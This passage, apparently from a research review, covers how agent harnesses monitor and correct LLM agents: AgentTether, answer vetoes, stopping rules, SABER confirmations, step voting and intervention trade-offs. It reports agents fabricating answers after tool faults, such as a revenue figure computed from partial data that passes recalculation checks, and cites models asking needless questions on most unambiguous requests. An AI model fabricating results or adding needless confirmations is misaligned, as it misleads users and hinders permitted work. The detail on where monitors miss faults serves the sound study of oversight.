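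AgentTether, which Zhao and colleagues tested on τ-bench's customer-service tasks, corrects the agent after a failed attempt and again during the next one. It first divides the failed run's trace into units, each containing what the agent saw, its reasoning, its action and the result. It links each unit to the next and to other units that share a record or an error. Two detectors then look for unusual units. One compares them with a model of normal work learned from 21,143 successful runs on other tasks, mostly terminal and programming work, and the other compares them with the rest of the same run. A language model receives the suspicious units and evidence of how the run failed, then identifies the cause and the turning point and gives some hints for recovery.

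AgentTether puts short instructions based on this diagnosis at the start of the next attempt. In one banking task, the agent had to deposit a $25 check before closing an account, but it left the amount out of the deposit call. When it had to diagnose the failure itself, it attributed the failure to the account details and repeated the faulty call. A useful instruction would be to include the amount and to close the account only after the deposit had gone through. AgentTether also records which problems earlier attempts fixed and which remain, so that fixing one problem is less likely to bring back another.

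Agents don't follow such instructions for long. Across 173 reruns with instructions but no further help, 99% of the agents complied at first, 71% were still complying at the fifth tool call, and about half had broken an instruction by the thirteenth. AgentTether therefore runs a cycle of checking, deciding and injecting throughout the new attempt:

1. After each tool result or text reply, it checks for repeated calls, drift from the task, unexpected actions and forgotten instructions.
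2. It decides whether to step in. It needs specific evidence, waits between corrections, and chooses the mildest one available.
3. It injects the correction by adding it to the tool result. If the agent was about to reply to the user, it inserts a new message instead.

The table shows how many failed tasks the agent Qwen3.7-max solved within three further attempts.

| Help given | All tasks (123) | Banking tasks (83) |
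|---|---:|---:|
| None | 53 | 22 |
| The benchmark's assessment of the outcome | 48 | 17 |
| The agent's own reflection | 55 | 22 |
| AgentTether's diagnosis | 74 | 39 |
| Diagnosis and corrections during the run | 85 | 49 |

The full system also used 13% fewer tokens than unaided retries. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, it repaired 56 of 86 failed banking tasks, compared with 15 for unaided retries.

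With corrections during the run, the agent solved 13 banking tasks that it had failed with the diagnosis alone, but failed three that it had solved that way. It received an average of 29 corrections on those three tasks and 11 on the 13 it newly solved. Repeated warnings about a necessary action seem to have kept the agent replanning instead of taking it.

It's less clear why the diagnosis works. Removing the detector trained on successful runs cut the total from 85 to 57, close to the result with no help. Yet the unit the system ranked most suspicious was typically 5.5 units from the first required action the agent got wrong, hardly better than the 6 units for a rule that picks a unit near the end of the run. The benchmark's own tests also determined which runs had failed and when to stop retrying. A company without such tests would have to rely on a monitor for both.

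### Vetoing the final answer

A monitor can also catch a fault just before the answer reaches the user. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested this with nine types of tool fault, including timeouts, refused permissions, corrupted output and results with missing data. They ran four agents on 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, for a total of 2,100 runs with a planned fault.

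Without a monitor, 17.3% of these runs ended in fabrication, in which the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported answer. The rate was highest for incomplete data, at 38%, compared with 15% for refused permissions. In one run, the agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

The monitor has two parts. Once an error has appeared, a supervisor (Claude Sonnet 4.6) reviews every step and can send the agent an instruction, such as telling it to stop repeating a call that will never succeed. The other part checks the final answer, mostly with ordinary code. It recalculates totals, averages and counts from the data the agent retrieved, and rejects the answer if its main values appear in no tool result. If the answer contains nothing to check, the code prompts the agent to restate it. A language model then checks only whether the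 answer addresses a different question from the one asked. The agent can revise a rejected answer once.

An earlier version simply asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

| | Correct | Fabricated | Reported failure or gave no result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |
| Supervisor and code checks | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% |
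| Same, plus the language model's check | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% |

The language model's check accounts for 1.6 points of the gain in correct answers and 2.6 points of the fall in fabrication. The rest comes from the supervisor and the code checks, but Kaynar and colleagues don't report their effects separately. The supervisor was a stronger model than any of the agents, so it may have helped them solve tasks in addition to catching their mistakes. A short instruction not to invent values, with no monitor, cut fabrication to 13.7% but did not increase correct answers.

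When data was incomplete, even the full monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, because no error had appeared. The $32,000 figure would pass the recalculation because it is the correct sum of the rows the agent received.

### Stopping a run

If the data is unavailable, the best outcome is for the agent to stop and say so. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* proposes that agents quit when they lack confidence, and tests the idea on 12 models. But it is hard to write a good rule for when to stop. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) describes a deployed system with a rule that ended long runs. Its developers disabled the rule after finding that 97.4% of tasks that went past 15 steps succeeded.

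A harness can also stop a run and start again. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a system that restarts unpromising runs and saves 14.6–20.4% of tokens at a 5% false alarm rate. But a restart won't help if the task is too hard for the model. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) tested whether alarms identify bad runs that a retry can fix, and found no support for this in data from recent coding agents.

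### Asking before a change

People can supply information that the agent lacks, but their attention is limited. The models in *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) asked needless questions on 82–93% of unambiguous requests. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reserves questions for steps that change something, such as cancelling a booking or issuing a refund. Such steps made up 14–18% of all steps on τ-bench, so the user has to answer a question at about one step in six.

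To test whether steps that make changes matter more than steps that only read information, Cuadron and colleagues compared each run with a correct solution to the same task. They counted how many extra or missing steps of each kind the run had, then estimated how each difference affected the odds of success. Each extra or missing change cut the odds by 87–96% on airline tasks and 55–92% on retail tasks, depending on the model. Each extra or missing read-only step cut them by 1–19%. For an agent with an 80% chance of success, or odds of 4 to 1, a 96% cut in the odds leaves a 14% chance, while a 19% cut leaves 76%.

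The comparison suggests that the moment before a change is a good time to check, since a mistake is often still harmless then. It doesn't show that mistakes begin at the steps that make changes. τ-bench checks the final database state, so an unwanted cancellation will usually make the run fail, while an unnecessary search changes nothing. An agent may also cancel the wrong booking because it misread a record three steps earlier.

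In one example, a customer asks to change a basic economy ticket, which the airline's rules don't allow, and the agent tries to cancel the flight. SABER holds back the cancellation while a second model explains it in plain language and asks for confirmation, so the customer can keep the ticket. SABER also reminds the agent of the relevant rules before it makes a change, and shortens the conversation to the most relevant parts.

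On a corrected version of the airline tasks, SABER raised the success rate from 58.5% to 78.2% for Qwen3-Thinking and from 72.1% to 80.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 improved only from 78.9% to 82.0%, or about five more successes in 150 attempts. In a separate test with Qwen3-Thinking, reminders and confirmations each added about 10 points on airline tasks when used alone, and about 20 when used together. On retail tasks, each added about 14 points alone, but the two together added only 11.

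A language model played the customer in these tests. Real customers may approve a request without reading it or miss a mistake in it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent and felt confident even though they missed defects that caused no error.

### Voting on each small step

For some tasks, a harness can correct mistakes before they affect anything. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split a task into single steps and sampled several answers to each. The harness accepted an answer once it had k more votes than any other. If each sample is correct with probability p, and all the wrong samples agree with one another (the worst case), the vote picks the correct answer with probability

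1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For a task with s steps, the chance that every vote is right is this number raised to the power s. The table shows the effect for p = 99% and a task of about a million steps.

| Required lead k | Error rate per step after voting | Chance of no errors in 1,048,575 steps |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | about 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | about 0% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

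Raising the required lead by one vote divides the error rate by about 99, so the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But each sample must be more likely to be right than wrong, and the samples must err independently. If a wrong answer is the model's most likely output at some step, more votes make that answer more likely to win.

Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Using GPT-4.1-mini and a lead of three votes, the system made every move correctly. The model's error rate was well below 1%, so its chance of success was much higher than the 34% in the table. The harness also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since the model often produced these when its reasoning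 had gone wrong. Without this filter, more steps had two wrong votes in a row than would be expected if errors were independent.

The puzzle is easy to split into separate steps because the disk positions and the previous move are all the model needs from earlier steps, so each call can start with a short, fresh prompt. The harness can compare proposed moves exactly, and it applies no move until the vote is over. The prompt also contained the strategy for solving the puzzle, so the model only had to carry it out. The same method might suit applying a fixed rule to thousands of separate records.

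Most agent work is harder to divide. Two correct shell commands may be worded differently, which makes votes hard to compare, and the harness may be unable to determine in advance which facts a step needs. At step 2 of the git run, several samples could easily have contained the same assumption about the repository's location. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results with agents that divide up the work themselves, but only for multiplying large numbers.

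### When an interruption does more harm than good

Interrupting a run can rescue it, but it can also derail a run that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express the net effect as

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

Interrupting a run helps only if p > d/(r + d), where p is the share of runs that would fail without the interruption, r is the share of those runs that succeed because of it, and d is the share of otherwise successful runs that it causes to fail.

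Vasudev and colleagues trained a small model to predict failure. When it raised an alarm, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or warned the agent that it would probably fail. In a trial on 50 simulated household tasks, Qwen3-8B failed 89.3% of the time without interruptions. Interrupting it rescued 12% of the runs that would have failed (r) and derailed 56% of those that would have succeeded (d). The formula gives 0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56, a gain of 4.7 percentage points. On question-answering tasks, where the agents failed less often, no version of the method improved any agent's success rate. Even with the best version, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 64% to 38.5%, although the monitor's overall AUROC was 0.94.

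Both r and d are partly luck, because a repeated run can end differently even without an interruption. If the interruption had no effect, about as many runs would switch from failure to success as from success to failure, so p·r would about equal (1 − p)·d. If the 56% measured for d were all luck, luck would also produce an r of about 7%, more than half of the measured 12%. The net change is still a fair estimate of the interruption's overall effect, but r and d each exaggerate what the interruption did.

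These interruptions didn't tell the agent what was wrong, so they are weak evidence against more specific corrections. AgentTether's results are also inconclusive, because it ran only on tasks the agent had already failed. The experiment therefore couldn't measure how often it would ruin a run that was going well.

The formula also shows why a monitor that helps on hard tasks can do harm on easy ones. On software runs, GPT-5.5 has a recall of 82% and a false alarm rate of 55%. If a warning rescued 30% of the failing runs it reached and ruined 10% of the sound ones, warnings would raise the success rate by almost 10 points when half of all runs would otherwise fail, but lower it by 2.5 points when only a tenth would.

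A better policy estimates whether an interruption will help, not just whether the run will fail, since some failing runs cannot be saved. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) compares policies by their regret, the average loss relative to the best choice. Regret was 0.286 for interrupting when failure looked likely, 0.263 for interrupting at every checkpoint, and 0.088 for a policy based on the estimated value of interrupting. Vasudev and colleagues suggest letting runs finish uninterrupted and then choosing among them, as Scout does, though this requires several runs per task.

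A monitor can also wait to see whether the agent corrects itself. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents recovered from many errors without help, typically within two steps. But in the failed terminal runs described earlier, the median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was only one step. Waiting two steps is reasonable if the agent is searching files, but not if its next action is a payment.
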